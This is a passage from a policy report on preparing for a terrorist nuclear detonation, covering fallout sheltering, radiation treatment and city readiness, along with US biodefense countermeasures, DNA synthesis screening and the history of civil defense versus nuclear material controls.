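Someone who left the Capitol 15 minutes after the explosion would receive about 250 rem while walking out of the fallout area through the rubble. Leaving after an hour would cut this to 62 rem, after two hours to 28 rem and after a day to 1.5 rem. A person in a good shelter would receive little radiation while waiting. In the core of a large office building, with a protection factor of 100, the total dose would be 17 rem for a person who left after a day and 70 rem for one who left after an hour.

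With weaker shelter the best time to leave comes sooner, and it also depends on the distance to clean ground. In the Los Angeles simulation, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory compared the area around a hospital, about a mile's walk from the edge of the fallout, with the area around a fire station half a mile from the edge:

| Shelter and protection factor | Hospital: best time to leave | Lowest total dose (rem) | Fire station: best time to leave | Lowest total dose (rem) |
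|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core of a large building (100) | 4 days | 20 | 11 hours | 16 |
| Shallow basement (10) | 5 hours | 215 | 1 hour | 95 |
| Wooden house without a basement (3) | 30 minutes | 460 | At once | 0 |

The last row contains the strongest case for early evacuation. A person in a wooden house near the fire station who immediately walked the right way would avoid the fallout. Staying inside for a day would mean a dose of about 600 rem, which is a third of the outdoor dose but still nearly always fatal without treatment. However, the fallout would arrive within 14 minutes, and residents could not know where its edge would be.

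Buddemeier and Dillon simulated an explosion in Washington using the weather at noon on the 15th of each month in 2006. Winds at different heights often blew the fallout in different directions. In July it split into two branches, so a person who fled one might have walked into the other. Many earlier plans assumed instead that fallout would form a cigar shape, which people could escape by walking out to the side.

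People farther away have more time to evacuate but gain less by leaving immediately. Ten miles from the Washington explosion, the fallout takes about half an hour to arrive, so people who left within 15 minutes might escape it. But those who stayed in a shallow basement for about two hours and then left would receive only about 14 rem, too little to cause radiation sickness. If many people tried to drive away, traffic jams could trap them in their cars as the fallout came down.

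Buddemeier gave *The New York Times* citywide estimates for Los Angeles in December 2010. If nobody a mile or more from the explosion took shelter, fallout would kill or injure 285,000 people. Shelter no better than a car would reduce that to 125,000, and a shallow basement to 45,000. In the core of a large building or an underground garage, there would be no significant exposures. Most people would go indoors without being told, so 125,000 is a fairer baseline for measuring what good advice could achieve. Moving everybody from poor shelter to a shallow basement would prevent 80,000 deaths and injuries.

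A model by Lawrence Wein of Stanford's business school also supports sheltering in place. Stanford GSB's *A Study Calls for Sheltering-in-Place in the Event of Nuclear Attack* reports that a 10-kiloton bomb on the National Mall would kill almost 80,000 people soon after the explosion. Of 360,000 survivors without a vehicle, 43,000 would die if they tried to leave immediately. Wein found that sheltering in basements saved about twice as many lives as sheltering above ground. He and his coauthors were more confident in this recommendation than in their estimates of deaths.

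These results depend on how people behave. Parents may go out to fetch their children, and FEMA expects many people to leave on their own despite advice to shelter. Officials therefore need to explain why sheltering matters before an attack happens, when people have time to make family plans.

### Treating radiation sickness

A person who has received a dangerous dose may vomit within hours, feel better for days or weeks, and then become seriously ill. Above about 200 rem, damage to the bone marrow leaves the body short of white blood cells, which fight infection, and platelets, which stop bleeding. FEMA gives the outlook for people who receive no treatment:

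| Whole-body dose (rem) | Main damage | Likely outcome without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | Early damage to bone marrow | More than 90% survive |
| 200–350 | Moderate to severe damage to bone marrow | Survival probable |
| 350–550 | Severe damage to bone marrow, slight damage to the gut | About half die, within 3.5 to 6 weeks |
| 550–750 | Severe loss of blood cells, moderate damage to the gut | Death probable within 2 to 3 weeks |

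Doctors can treat victims with antibiotics, transfusions and drugs called cytokines, which make the bone marrow produce more blood cells. By 2021 the Food and Drug Administration had approved four of these drugs for radiation injury. Medical staff must first find out who needs them. Most victims will not have worn a radiation meter, but staff can estimate the dose from where a person was, how soon vomiting began and how quickly one type of white blood cell disappears. Vomiting alone is an unreliable sign because fear and other illnesses can cause it.

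Medical staff usually treat broken bones, bleeding and burns first. Radiation makes these injuries more dangerous because it lowers white blood cell counts, leaving patients less able to fight infected wounds. If supplies are short, staff may give only comfort care to some patients with doses above 600 rem whom they would otherwise try to save. They are supposed to reconsider those decisions as help arrives.

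Radiation sickness takes time to become severe, so a surviving country has time to move patients. The Radiation Injury Treatment Network, a group of American blood disease and cancer specialists, has plans for taking them. Burns and severe bleeding need treatment much sooner. Many people with potentially fatal wounds will die unless they are treated within 12 hours, but FEMA tells cities to expect no drugs from the national stockpile for at least 24. The United States had about 1,800 burn-center beds in 2019, and a single explosion could leave tens or hundreds of thousands of people needing immediate lifesaving care.

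### The cost of an attack on Long Beach

Most of the Livermore work concerns fallout. *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (Meade and Molander, 2006), a RAND study, examined the wider consequences of a hypothetical 10-kiloton bomb exploding in a shipping container at the Port of Long Beach, near Los Angeles. The study combined an analysis of the damage with games in which players had to decide what to do next. It built on a 2004 exercise whose participants, according to Molander's testimony for RAND, included senior officials and the owners of critical infrastructure.

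The security news site OODA Loop reported at the time that the explosion would kill about 60,000 people immediately and expose another 150,000 to hazardous radiation. The study also estimated that six million people might try to leave the Los Angeles area and that two to three million might need new homes because of contamination. Random Lengths News' *What If the 'Big One' Is A Bomb?* (2006) quotes the study's estimate that early costs "could exceed $1 trillion." That was about ten times the economic loss from the September 11, 2001, attacks.

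Some of that cost depends on what officials decide after the explosion. They would want to close other ports in case another container held a bomb, but a long closure would cut off supplies to factories and shops across the country. The $1 trillion estimate therefore covers one scenario, and a different response could make the total much higher or lower. Better sheltering would save many people from radiation sickness but would do little to reopen the ports.

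### More bombs and the search for their source

In April 2007 Ashton Carter, Michael May and William Perry brought officials, scientists and journalists together to discuss the first 24 hours after an attack. Perry had been defense secretary, Carter would become defense secretary in 2015, and May had directed the Livermore laboratory. In *The Day After*, the three warned that a group that had obtained one bomb might have two or three more, and could claim to have more even if it had none left. People in cities far from the explosion might then want to leave, so officials everywhere would have to decide whether to encourage them.

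The three argued that the federal government should plan to take charge, because the disaster would overwhelm any city or state. Buddemeier, by contrast, told emergency managers in 2018 that the most important decisions come in the first minutes and hours, and "are not going to be coming from Washington, D.C.," according to FEMA. The two views are compatible if local officials send the first alert and the federal government takes over the parts of the response that need national resources. But if a city relies on Washington for the first day, people whom shelter could have saved will probably die.

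Finding out where the bomb came from would be urgent, to stop another attack and to decide whether any government was responsible. Scientists can analyze the residue for clues to the source of the bomb's uranium or plutonium. In an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, the three warn against immediately retaliating against the country where the material originated. Its government might not know that anyone had stolen or sold a bomb, and investigators would need its help to learn how many bombs were missing. The three would threaten retaliation only against a government that refused to cooperate.

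### How ready cities are

After workshops with state and local officials, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported in 2009 that no community had a coordinated regional plan for the aftermath of a small nuclear explosion. In a 2013 Government Accountability Office survey of big-city emergency managers, fewer than half of the cities that responded had a specific plan for a nuclear or radiological attack. Most of the others expected to use their general disaster plans. Those plans would help with shelters and traffic but might not include an instruction to keep fire crews indoors for the first hour.

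Cities now have more planning material. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists ready-made emergency messages in 29 languages and a public information campaign that New York City ran in 2022. The laboratory has also trained responders, and its *Buddemeier trains emergency responders* describes a Los Angeles County workshop whose second day drew more than 150 police officers, firefighters, paramedics and others. The Army has rehearsed its part in large exercises in Indiana that simulated a 10-kiloton explosion in an American city. None of this tests whether ordinary people would go indoors and stay there, or how hospitals would handle thousands of real patients.

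The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed ending the Hospital Preparedness Program, the main federal source of money for preparing hospitals for disasters. President Trump said in June 2025 that he wanted to wean states off FEMA. But the Energy Department wants more money for counterterrorism and counterproliferation in fiscal 2027. The increase would support the specialists who would search for a second bomb, map the fallout and help trace the nuclear material, but it would do little for burn patients who could not find a hospital bed.

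### Objections to planning

Some people object that instructions for surviving a nuclear explosion make one seem normal or acceptable. New York's 2022 campaign drew this criticism, partly because its video began by calmly telling viewers that there had been a nuclear attack. The objection resembles the Cold War argument that shelters would make leaders more willing to fight, but it is weaker here because advice on sheltering does not give a president a new reason to start a war with terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favors disarmament, supported teaching the public about fallout and thought it a better use of resources than preparing for thousands of Russian missiles.

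The 2022 guidance makes that distinction less clear. FEMA's earlier editions dealt with explosions of up to 10 kilotons, but the current one also covers 100-kiloton bombs and attacks by other countries, in which people might have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile. Getting indoors is still good advice in a nuclear war, but the assumption that help will arrive within three days is much less likely to hold. People who heard only the encouraging part could underestimate how destructive a war would be.

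The other objection is that planning takes money and attention from prevention. Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, told CBS News that the "real answer" was to stop a bomb overseas, before anyone loaded it onto a ship. Planners mostly agree that prevention comes first. DomPrep, a trade publication, quotes the report by Carter, May and Perry as saying that "prevention remains by far the best protection against nuclear terrorism." They reply that decades of prevention work have not reduced the chance of an attack to zero.

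The reply is convincing for cheap measures. If good sheltering would prevent 80,000 deaths and injuries in Los Angeles, then even at Bunn's optimistic ten-year risk of 0.78 percent, it would reduce expected casualties by about 600 a decade, or about 300 if only half the public follows the advice. Writing an alert and teaching people to use it costs very little by comparison. Hospital beds, drugs and trained burn teams cost far more, so they do compete with prevention for funding, although they would also help after an earthquake or a large industrial accident.

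## Why biodefense after 2001 relied on countermeasures

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, and five people died. The government responded mainly by paying for medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and tests for use in an attack. By 2025 it was spending $6.7 billion a year on them and related work. It also restricted access to dangerous pathogens, but these are harder to secure than uranium because they reproduce and most live in nature. Countermeasures also made sense because doctors can often help people after exposure.

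### The anthrax letters

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax between October 4 and November 20, 2001, from at least four letters. Eleven people had the inhaled form of the disease, and five of them died. The other 11 had the skin form and survived.

Health officials gave antibiotics to about 30,000 people who might have inhaled anthrax spores. They advised about 10,000 of them to continue for 60 days, because spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. Only 44 percent took the drugs for the full period, but officials learned of no cases among the 10,000. Nobody knows how many would have fallen ill without treatment. A mail-sorting center in Washington, where two of the dead had worked, stayed closed for more than two years.

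The Justice Department closed the 2001 anthrax letters case in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a $5.8 million settlement. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why investigators ruled Hatfill out.

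The case against Ivins rested partly on a flask of spores in his care. According to the National Academies, the flask contained all the genetic variants that the FBI had tested for. Good Morning America reported that the academies found the spores in the letters "consistent with" the flask. It also reported their conclusions that someone had grown the letter spores in at least one further step and that other sources remained possible. The reviewers judged only the science. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late nights in the laboratory, so the review weakens the case against him but does not clear him.

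If the FBI was right, the person behind the 2001 anthrax attacks was a trusted employee of a laboratory that worked on defenses against anthrax. The known nuclear thefts also involved insiders.

### Pathogens and fissile material

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because, unlike bacteria, it doesn't multiply. A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. With enough nutrients, a single cell could become a gram of bacteria after about 40 doublings, which takes less than two days at one doubling an hour. A thief therefore needs to take far less than any inventory could detect.

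| | Fissile material | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Soil, animals and patients, as well as laboratories |
| Amount a thief needs | Kilograms | A sample too small to see |
| Detection | Characteristic radiation | Laboratory tests, which harmless relatives can confuse |
| Legitimate users | Hundreds of buildings in about 22 countries | Hospitals, universities and drug companies almost everywhere |
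| Time to treat victims | None for the blast, days for radiation sickness | Usually days |

Unlike most pathogens, smallpox was for a time nearly as controllable as plutonium. Vaccination had eliminated it in nature by 1977, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep the live virus. But in 2018 Canadian researchers published how they had built horsepox, a related virus, from commercially ordered DNA.

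Turning a pathogen into a weapon also takes skill. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and made nobody ill, partly because it had a harmless vaccine strain. Skill may therefore be the main obstacle, and it is harder to control than uranium, especially if AI models can supply some of it. However, CGSR (2026), a research center at the Livermore laboratory, found "no good explanation" for the near absence of biological attacks, since the technical barriers seem low. We can't safely credit either countermeasures or controls for that record.

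The delay before symptoms gives a government time to treat people exposed in a biological attack. Inhaled anthrax often takes about a week to make people ill, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if taken before then. Smallpox usually takes 10 to 14 days, and vaccination within about four days of exposure can prevent it or make it milder. American cities plan to get antibiotics to their entire populations within 48 hours of a decision to do so. That schedule is demanding, but it allows far more time than the roughly ten minutes people near a nuclear explosion would have to get indoors.

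### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members, including the great powers. In that respect it is fairer than the Nonproliferation Treaty, but it has no inspectors. It also permits work on pathogens for peaceful purposes, such as growing anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether the work is legal depends partly on its purpose.

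The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, less than two months before the first anthrax letters. It argued that inspections would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. The first point is strong because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

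Inspections can still uncover evidence of a biological weapons program, as they did in Iraq. UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrients for culturing bacteria, and could not account for 17 tons of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced biological warfare agents. But those inspectors had sweeping powers that Iraq had accepted after losing a war, and few governments would grant them voluntarily. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspection system.

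### Project BioShield and the stockpile

Few companies will develop an anthrax drug on their own, because governments are almost the only buyers. Congress tried to solve this through the Project BioShield Act of 2004, with $5.6 billion over ten years. The health department could promise to buy a product years before it was ready, which gave the developer a guaranteed market.

The first big contract went to VaxGen, a small California company, which won $877.5 million in 2004 to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable, and the government canceled the contract two years later without receiving a dose. After about a decade, the government had committed roughly $3.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, and still lacked countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most dangerous.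 Congress had diverted some of the fund to other purposes.

Results improved after Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to pay for the expensive late stages of countermeasure development. *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, credits BARDA's investments with 110 approvals, licenses and clearances by March 2026. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to anthrax or smallpox, so some of the approvals rest on animal experiments. It is uncertain how well those products would work in a large attack.

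The Strategic National Stockpile, which dates from 1999, stores drugs and vaccines. After 2001 it acquired enough smallpox vaccine for every American. In late 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination program that was meant to start with about half a million health workers, but fewer than 40,000 accepted. The vaccine had rare, serious side effects, and nobody had caught smallpox since 1978.

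Stockpiles also expire. The government once owned about 20 million doses of Jynneos, a newer and safer smallpox vaccine, but only 2,400 usable doses remained in the stockpile when mpox, a related disease, began spreading in 2022. The earlier investment still helped, because the vaccine already existed and the manufacturer held more doses in Denmark. Americans received more than a million doses.

Each new product adds to the cost of restocking. ASPR expects to need $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029 to restock 13 products that the government first bought through BioShield. The whole stockpile received $1 billion in 2026.

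### BioWatch and its false alarms

Treatment works best before people feel ill, so an early alarm could save many lives. In 2003 the government began installing BioWatch, a network of air samplers that now covers about 30 cities. Technicians collect the samplers' filters and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of certain pathogens. GAO found that confirming a pathogen could take 12 to 36 hours. A result that late would still be useful against anthrax if officials trusted it.

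Officials had little reason to act on a BioWatch alarm alone. The system produced 149 false positives from 2003 to 2014, about one a month, and cost $87 million in 2014, according to the public radio station WRVO (2015). At that rate, if a real attack on a covered city happened once a century and BioWatch never missed one, there would be more than 1,200 false alarms for every real one. A mayor deciding whether to give antibiotics to a million people would be tempted to wait for the first patients, in which case the system would save no time.

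The government also didn't know how large an attack had to be for BioWatch to detect it. GAO advised against upgrading the system until the government found out. By then the Department of Homeland Security had canceled an automated version meant to give results within six hours. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that this version would have cost $3.1 billion in its first five years and that the prototypes were neither durable nor sensitive enough.

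A later program to replace BioWatch had similar trouble. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can look like a pathogen to its sensors. The Department of Homeland Security paused the work, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

### Controls on laboratories and exports

In 1995 an Ohio white supremacist named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Having them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters it extended the rules to cover possession.

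These rules became the Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories must register before holding any of about 60 pathogens and toxins. The FBI checks everyone with access, and inspectors visit the laboratories. Ivins had legitimate access to anthrax, so a list of approved people would not have stopped him. Since 2012, laboratories have also had to keep assessing the reliability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents.

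The Australia Group, formed in 1985 and now made up of more than 40 governments, coordinates export controls on pathogens and on equipment such as large fermenters. These controls can slow a state program, but they do little about samples already inside a country. HSToday's *New national biodefense strategy lays out steps for agencies* quotes the U.S. government's 2022 warning that laboratories in many countries lack appropriate security.

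The United States has also restricted research. In the summer of 2026 the White House barred federal money for seven kinds of experiments, including some that could make pathogens spread more easily. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favored tighter rules, thinks the vague wording could make the policy too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government had paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Restrictions like these interrupt far more useful work than a ban on enriching uranium to bomb grade does.

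### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online. Before making it, a supplier can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) calls synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint. It is probably biology's closest equivalent to fissile material, because it is a physical product that relatively few companies sell.

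The weakness of screening is that a buyer needs only one careless supplier. Monrad and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. If 80 percent screened and nine in ten of those recognized a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 percent of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would always succeed. The group therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

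American rules on nucleic acid screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House made screening by suppliers a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. It came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the uncertainty between the order and the replacement.

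According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new U.S. screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for eight years. New benchtop machines that make DNA must refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorized. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

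Privately funded laboratories are exempt, and a future president can change the policy. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover all suppliers. Bills in both chambers have bipartisan support. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026) describes a wide coalition for mandatory screening, including the heads of major AI companies.

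*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports two further objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University: the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and people can alter existing organisms without ordering a whole genome. Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that, in the longer term, rules based on lists of organisms and sequences fit newly engineered life poorly.

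### Spending on countermeasures and on denial

| Program | 2026 budget ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Developing countermeasures (BARDA) | 1,050 |
| Project BioShield | 850 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 |
| Converting reactors, removing nuclear material and securing foreign sites | 267 |
| All Energy Department nonproliferation programs | 2,367 |

The first four lines, from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, total $3.2 billion. That is about a third more than the Energy Department spends on nonproliferation and 12 times the combined funding for the three programs that deal most directly with nuclear material. The closest biological equivalent to those three is a Pentagon program that secures pathogens and tracks disease abroad, which costs roughly $200 million a year.

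The comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance. Laboratories and DNA suppliers pay for much of the work of denying attackers access to dangerous biological materials, so federal budgets don't include that spending. Some countermeasure spending would also make sense without terrorism, because influenza pandemics occur naturally.

Even so, biodefense agencies have never received what they say they need. ASPR puts the need for 2025 through 2029 at $66.9 billion, about twice what the government would spend at the level proposed for 2026. ASPR made that estimate without considering competing priorities, so it is closer to a wish list than a budget. The 2027 request would cut BARDA to $654 million, though about $105 million of the cut would only move salaries to another account. The administration also asked again to end the Hospital Preparedness Program, which Congress had kept at $240 million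 in 2026.

### What COVID-19 showed

The stockpile was poorly prepared for COVID-19. It had distributed about 100 million masks and respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. In early 2020 it held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. For most of the previous decade, nearly half of its annual budget had gone to anthrax vaccine, as *The New York Times* reported in 2021.

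COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than almost anyone expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and the first American volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16. The company could move quickly because it used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make a viral protein, so switching to a new virus mostly meant changing the sequence. The government also guaranteed a market, as BioShield had, by ordering doses before the trials had finished.

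The first US authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine came on December 11, 2020, eleven months after the virus's genome sequence was published. By then about 300,000 Americans had died. By one widely cited modeling estimate, the vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. Most of the eleven months went to trials and manufacturing, so designing vaccines faster would not have helped much by itself.

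The health department aims to have a pandemic influenza vaccine ready within 12 weeks of a declared pandemic. But in August 2025 it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, saying the technology did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Even if protection against infection fades, giving up a fast platform is a serious loss, because a vaccine that mainly prevents deaths would still be worth having early in a new pandemic.

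### The case for broader defenses

Preparing for one pathogen at a time is expensive. ASPR wants about $7 billion over five years for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and the family of viruses that includes Ebola and Marburg. An attacker could choose a different pathogen. Even within that family, the only approved vaccine and treatments work against the Zaire species of Ebola. In 2026 another species, Bundibugyo, caused a natural outbreak, and BARDA was planning to start developing products against it as needed.

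This is a good reason not to rely on such stockpiles alone, but a weak reason to abandon them. Few pathogens are as hardy as anthrax or as contagious and deadly as smallpox, so pushing an attacker toward a substitute may reduce the damage. ASPR has also moved toward broader preparation, with about 65 percent of its estimated need for emerging diseases and for products that work against several threats.

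Cleaner air and better respirators require no guess about the pathogen, as long as it spreads through the air. A standard model of airborne infection shows how much they might help:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

A dose of 1 here means enough to infect 63 percent of people. Doubling the supply of clean air in a room roughly halves the dose, and American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 cuts the dose to a tenth.

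| Chance of infection without protection | With twice the clean air | With an N95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 7% |
| 90% | 68% | 21% |

Cleaner air helps least when people inhale a large dose, as they might close to a deliberate release. It can help more against a contagious disease. If each patient infects 1.5 other people on average, cutting transmission by 40 percent lowers that to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Respirators protect better, but people need to have them and know about the danger. Filters and ventilation work even before anyone notices an attack, but they do nothing about germs in food or water.

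In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue that biological capabilities once limited to state programs are reaching many more people. If so, the list of pathogens to prepare for will keep growing, which favors defenses that don't depend on a list, such as cleaner indoor air. The main obstacle is the cost of refitting millions of buildings. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a ventilation standard for controlling airborne infection, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it in a building code.

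## Why civil defense faded and material controls lasted

American shelter programs faded mainly because Congress expected states and families to pay for shelters but never required anyone to build one. The United States agreed to limit missile defense in 1972 because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it and both superpowers had come to rely on retaliation. Controls on uranium and plutonium lasted because the materials are hard to make and can be counted, and because neither superpower wanted other countries to have them. The contrast is only partial, since part of civil defense continued as emergency management for storms and floods, and material controls always worked alongside other measures.

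### Testing the explanations for the fading

The decline of civil defense has four common explanations. An attacker could overcome the protection for less than the protection cost. A government committed to assured destruction saw population defenses as useless or dangerous. The public didn't believe in them. And the federal government left states and households to pay. If one of these was the general cause, programs that lasted should not have had that problem.

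| Explanation | US shelters | Swiss shelters | Missile defense | Response to one detonation | Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cheaper reply | Poor fit | Fits | Fits 1972, not the revivals | Fits | Poor fit |
| Assured destruction | Fits the 1970s, not the 1950s | Fits | Fits 1972, not the revivals | Fits | Fits |
| Public disbelief | Partial fit | No test | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
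| Costs left to states and households | Fits | Poor fit, unless payment is voluntary | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |

Attackers could offset shelters for less than the shelters cost, but that is a weak explanation for why shelter programs faded. By Kent's ratios, interceptors alone were a far worse buy than a mix that began with shelters, so if such ratios had governed budgets, missile defense would have lost its funding first. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998) puts spending on missile defense at about $107 billion in 1996 dollars, more than half of it in the previous 15 years. Federal civil defense from 1951 to 1980 cost about $12 billion in the same dollars.

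McNamara told Congress in early 1964 that a shelter program could save more lives per dollar than any further increase in offensive or defensive forces. He then approved smaller and smaller civil defense requests. Blanchard suspects that McNamara was using shelters to delay missile defense, since he could make them a precondition for it and knew that Congress would not pass the shelter bill. This is conjecture, but it would explain why he praised shelters while cutting their budget.

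Biodefense also fits this explanation poorly. An attacker can switch to a pathogen the government has no vaccine for, yet the government has kept buying vaccines. Planning for a single detonation fits better, since terrorists with one or two bombs can't respond by adding hundreds of warheads.

Congress cut Truman's civil defense funding requests by nine-tenths a decade before McNamara made assured destruction the standard for American forces. Supporters of civil defense nonetheless tended to blame that doctrine for the program's decline. *The New Case for Civil Defense*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that assured destruction dominated civil defense planning throughout the 1960s and 1970s.

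The doctrine explains the Nixon years better. Nixon's staff finished a study of larger civil defense programs in June 1970, but the administration did not act on it for two years. In May 1972, 21 days before Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow, the administration instead reorganized civil defense around local preparedness. Blanchard thinks the treaty was probably the deciding factor, because even a moderately effective shelter program would have looked odd alongside an agreement that accepted mutual vulnerability.

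The effect on spending was much larger for interceptors than for civil defense. By the Heritage Foundation's figures, spending on missile defense research fell from $2.1 billion in 1971 to $100 million in 1976, in 1977 dollars, while spending on civil defense fell from $110 million to $87 million. The Soviet Union signed the same treaty and kept a large civil defense program, so the treaty did not force a country to abandon civil defense. Several other cases in the table are consistent with the doctrine as an explanation only because it never applied to them, so they are weak evidence that it mattered.

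Public disbelief did the most damage where a program needed people to spend their own money. In March 1960, North Carolina's civil defense agency reported only 25 private homes with shelters statewide. But the US government kept its smallpox vaccine stockpile even though most American health workers who were offered the vaccine after 2001 turned it down. Switzerland requires property owners to provide a shelter or pay a fee, whether or not they expect the shelter to work.

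The Swiss case also changes the explanation based on cost. Swiss households paid for their shelters, and the program lasted, so the American mistake was to leave the cost with people who could decline to pay it. This revised explanation fits every case in the table except missile defense, which the federal government paid for. It also explains why preparations for a terrorist bomb are uneven. Cities can copy a federal phone alert for almost nothing, but few will pay for burn beds they may never need.

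### Why material controls lasted

Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium were just as hard to make in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed, as in 1968, when the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature. That difficulty made control possible, but it did not make governments agree to it. It has also helped sustain government funding, because officials can count the material they have removed. Terryn and Tully (2015), in *Factsheet*, report that American programs had helped remove all the weapons-grade uranium from 17 countries since 2004, enough for 165 bombs.

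Civil defense directors had nothing comparable to show in peacetime. In 1979 Bardyl Tirana, who had run the civil defense agency under Carter, estimated that a large nuclear exchange would kill about 140 million Americans and that the other 80 million would survive "by accident." He thought thirty years of civil defense might add six to eight million survivors, far fewer than officials had estimated a decade earlier. Yoshpe considers Tirana blunt but roughly right.

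An agreement is easier to reach when there are few suppliers, but somebody still has to push for it. Relatively few companies sell synthetic DNA, yet federal guidance on screening their orders stayed voluntary for 14 years. India's 1974 nuclear test gave nuclear exporters a reason to tighten their rules quickly. These exporters were governments, or companies that governments already licensed, so an agreement among a few governments covered most of the trade.

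The superpowers' common interest explains how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came about during the Cold War. That interest can't have been enough to secure compliance, because both superpowers also backed the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Unlike that convention, the nuclear treaty had inspectors and a material they could measure.

The common interest also did not last in every area. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Budget*, Russia rejected an American proposal in 2012 to renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement. The American program continued because it had begun working outside the former Soviet Union in 2004. By then the treaty and the IAEA also had their own members and staff, and did not need the United States and Russia to reach a new agreement every few years.

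The civilian benefits of nuclear technology gave countries a reason to accept inspections and gave exporters something to withhold. These benefits still help justify the nonproliferation budget. The Department of Energy (2025) said its nonproliferation programs also promote American industry and the expansion of nuclear power. But civilian nuclear assistance also supplied the reactor in which India made its plutonium, so it strengthened controls in some countries and undermined them in others.

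Of the four explanations for why material controls lasted, the chokepoint seems the most essential, because inspections, export rules and removals all depend on it. But their survival doesn't show how much they achieved, since American alliances and pressure were also holding back some of the same countries.

### Spending on civil defense and nonproliferation

By Yoshpe's figures, federal civil defense appropriations from 1951 to 1980 totaled about $4.7 billion in 1977 dollars. That is roughly $25 billion at today's consumer prices, or $850 million a year. In *Nuclear Security Spending*, Schwartz and Choubey counted federal spending on all nuclear programs in fiscal 2008. The table converts their figures to today's prices and adds the Energy Department's current budget.

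| Program | Fiscal year | Today's money ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defense, average year | 1951–80 | 0.85 |
| Civil defense, highest year | 1962 | 3.1 |
| Civil defense | 1980 | 0.4 |
| Nuclear threat reduction, all programs | 2008 | 7.9 |
| Nonproliferation programs within that total | 2008 | 1.5 |
| Preparing for a nuclear or radiological attack | 2008 | just under 1.1 |
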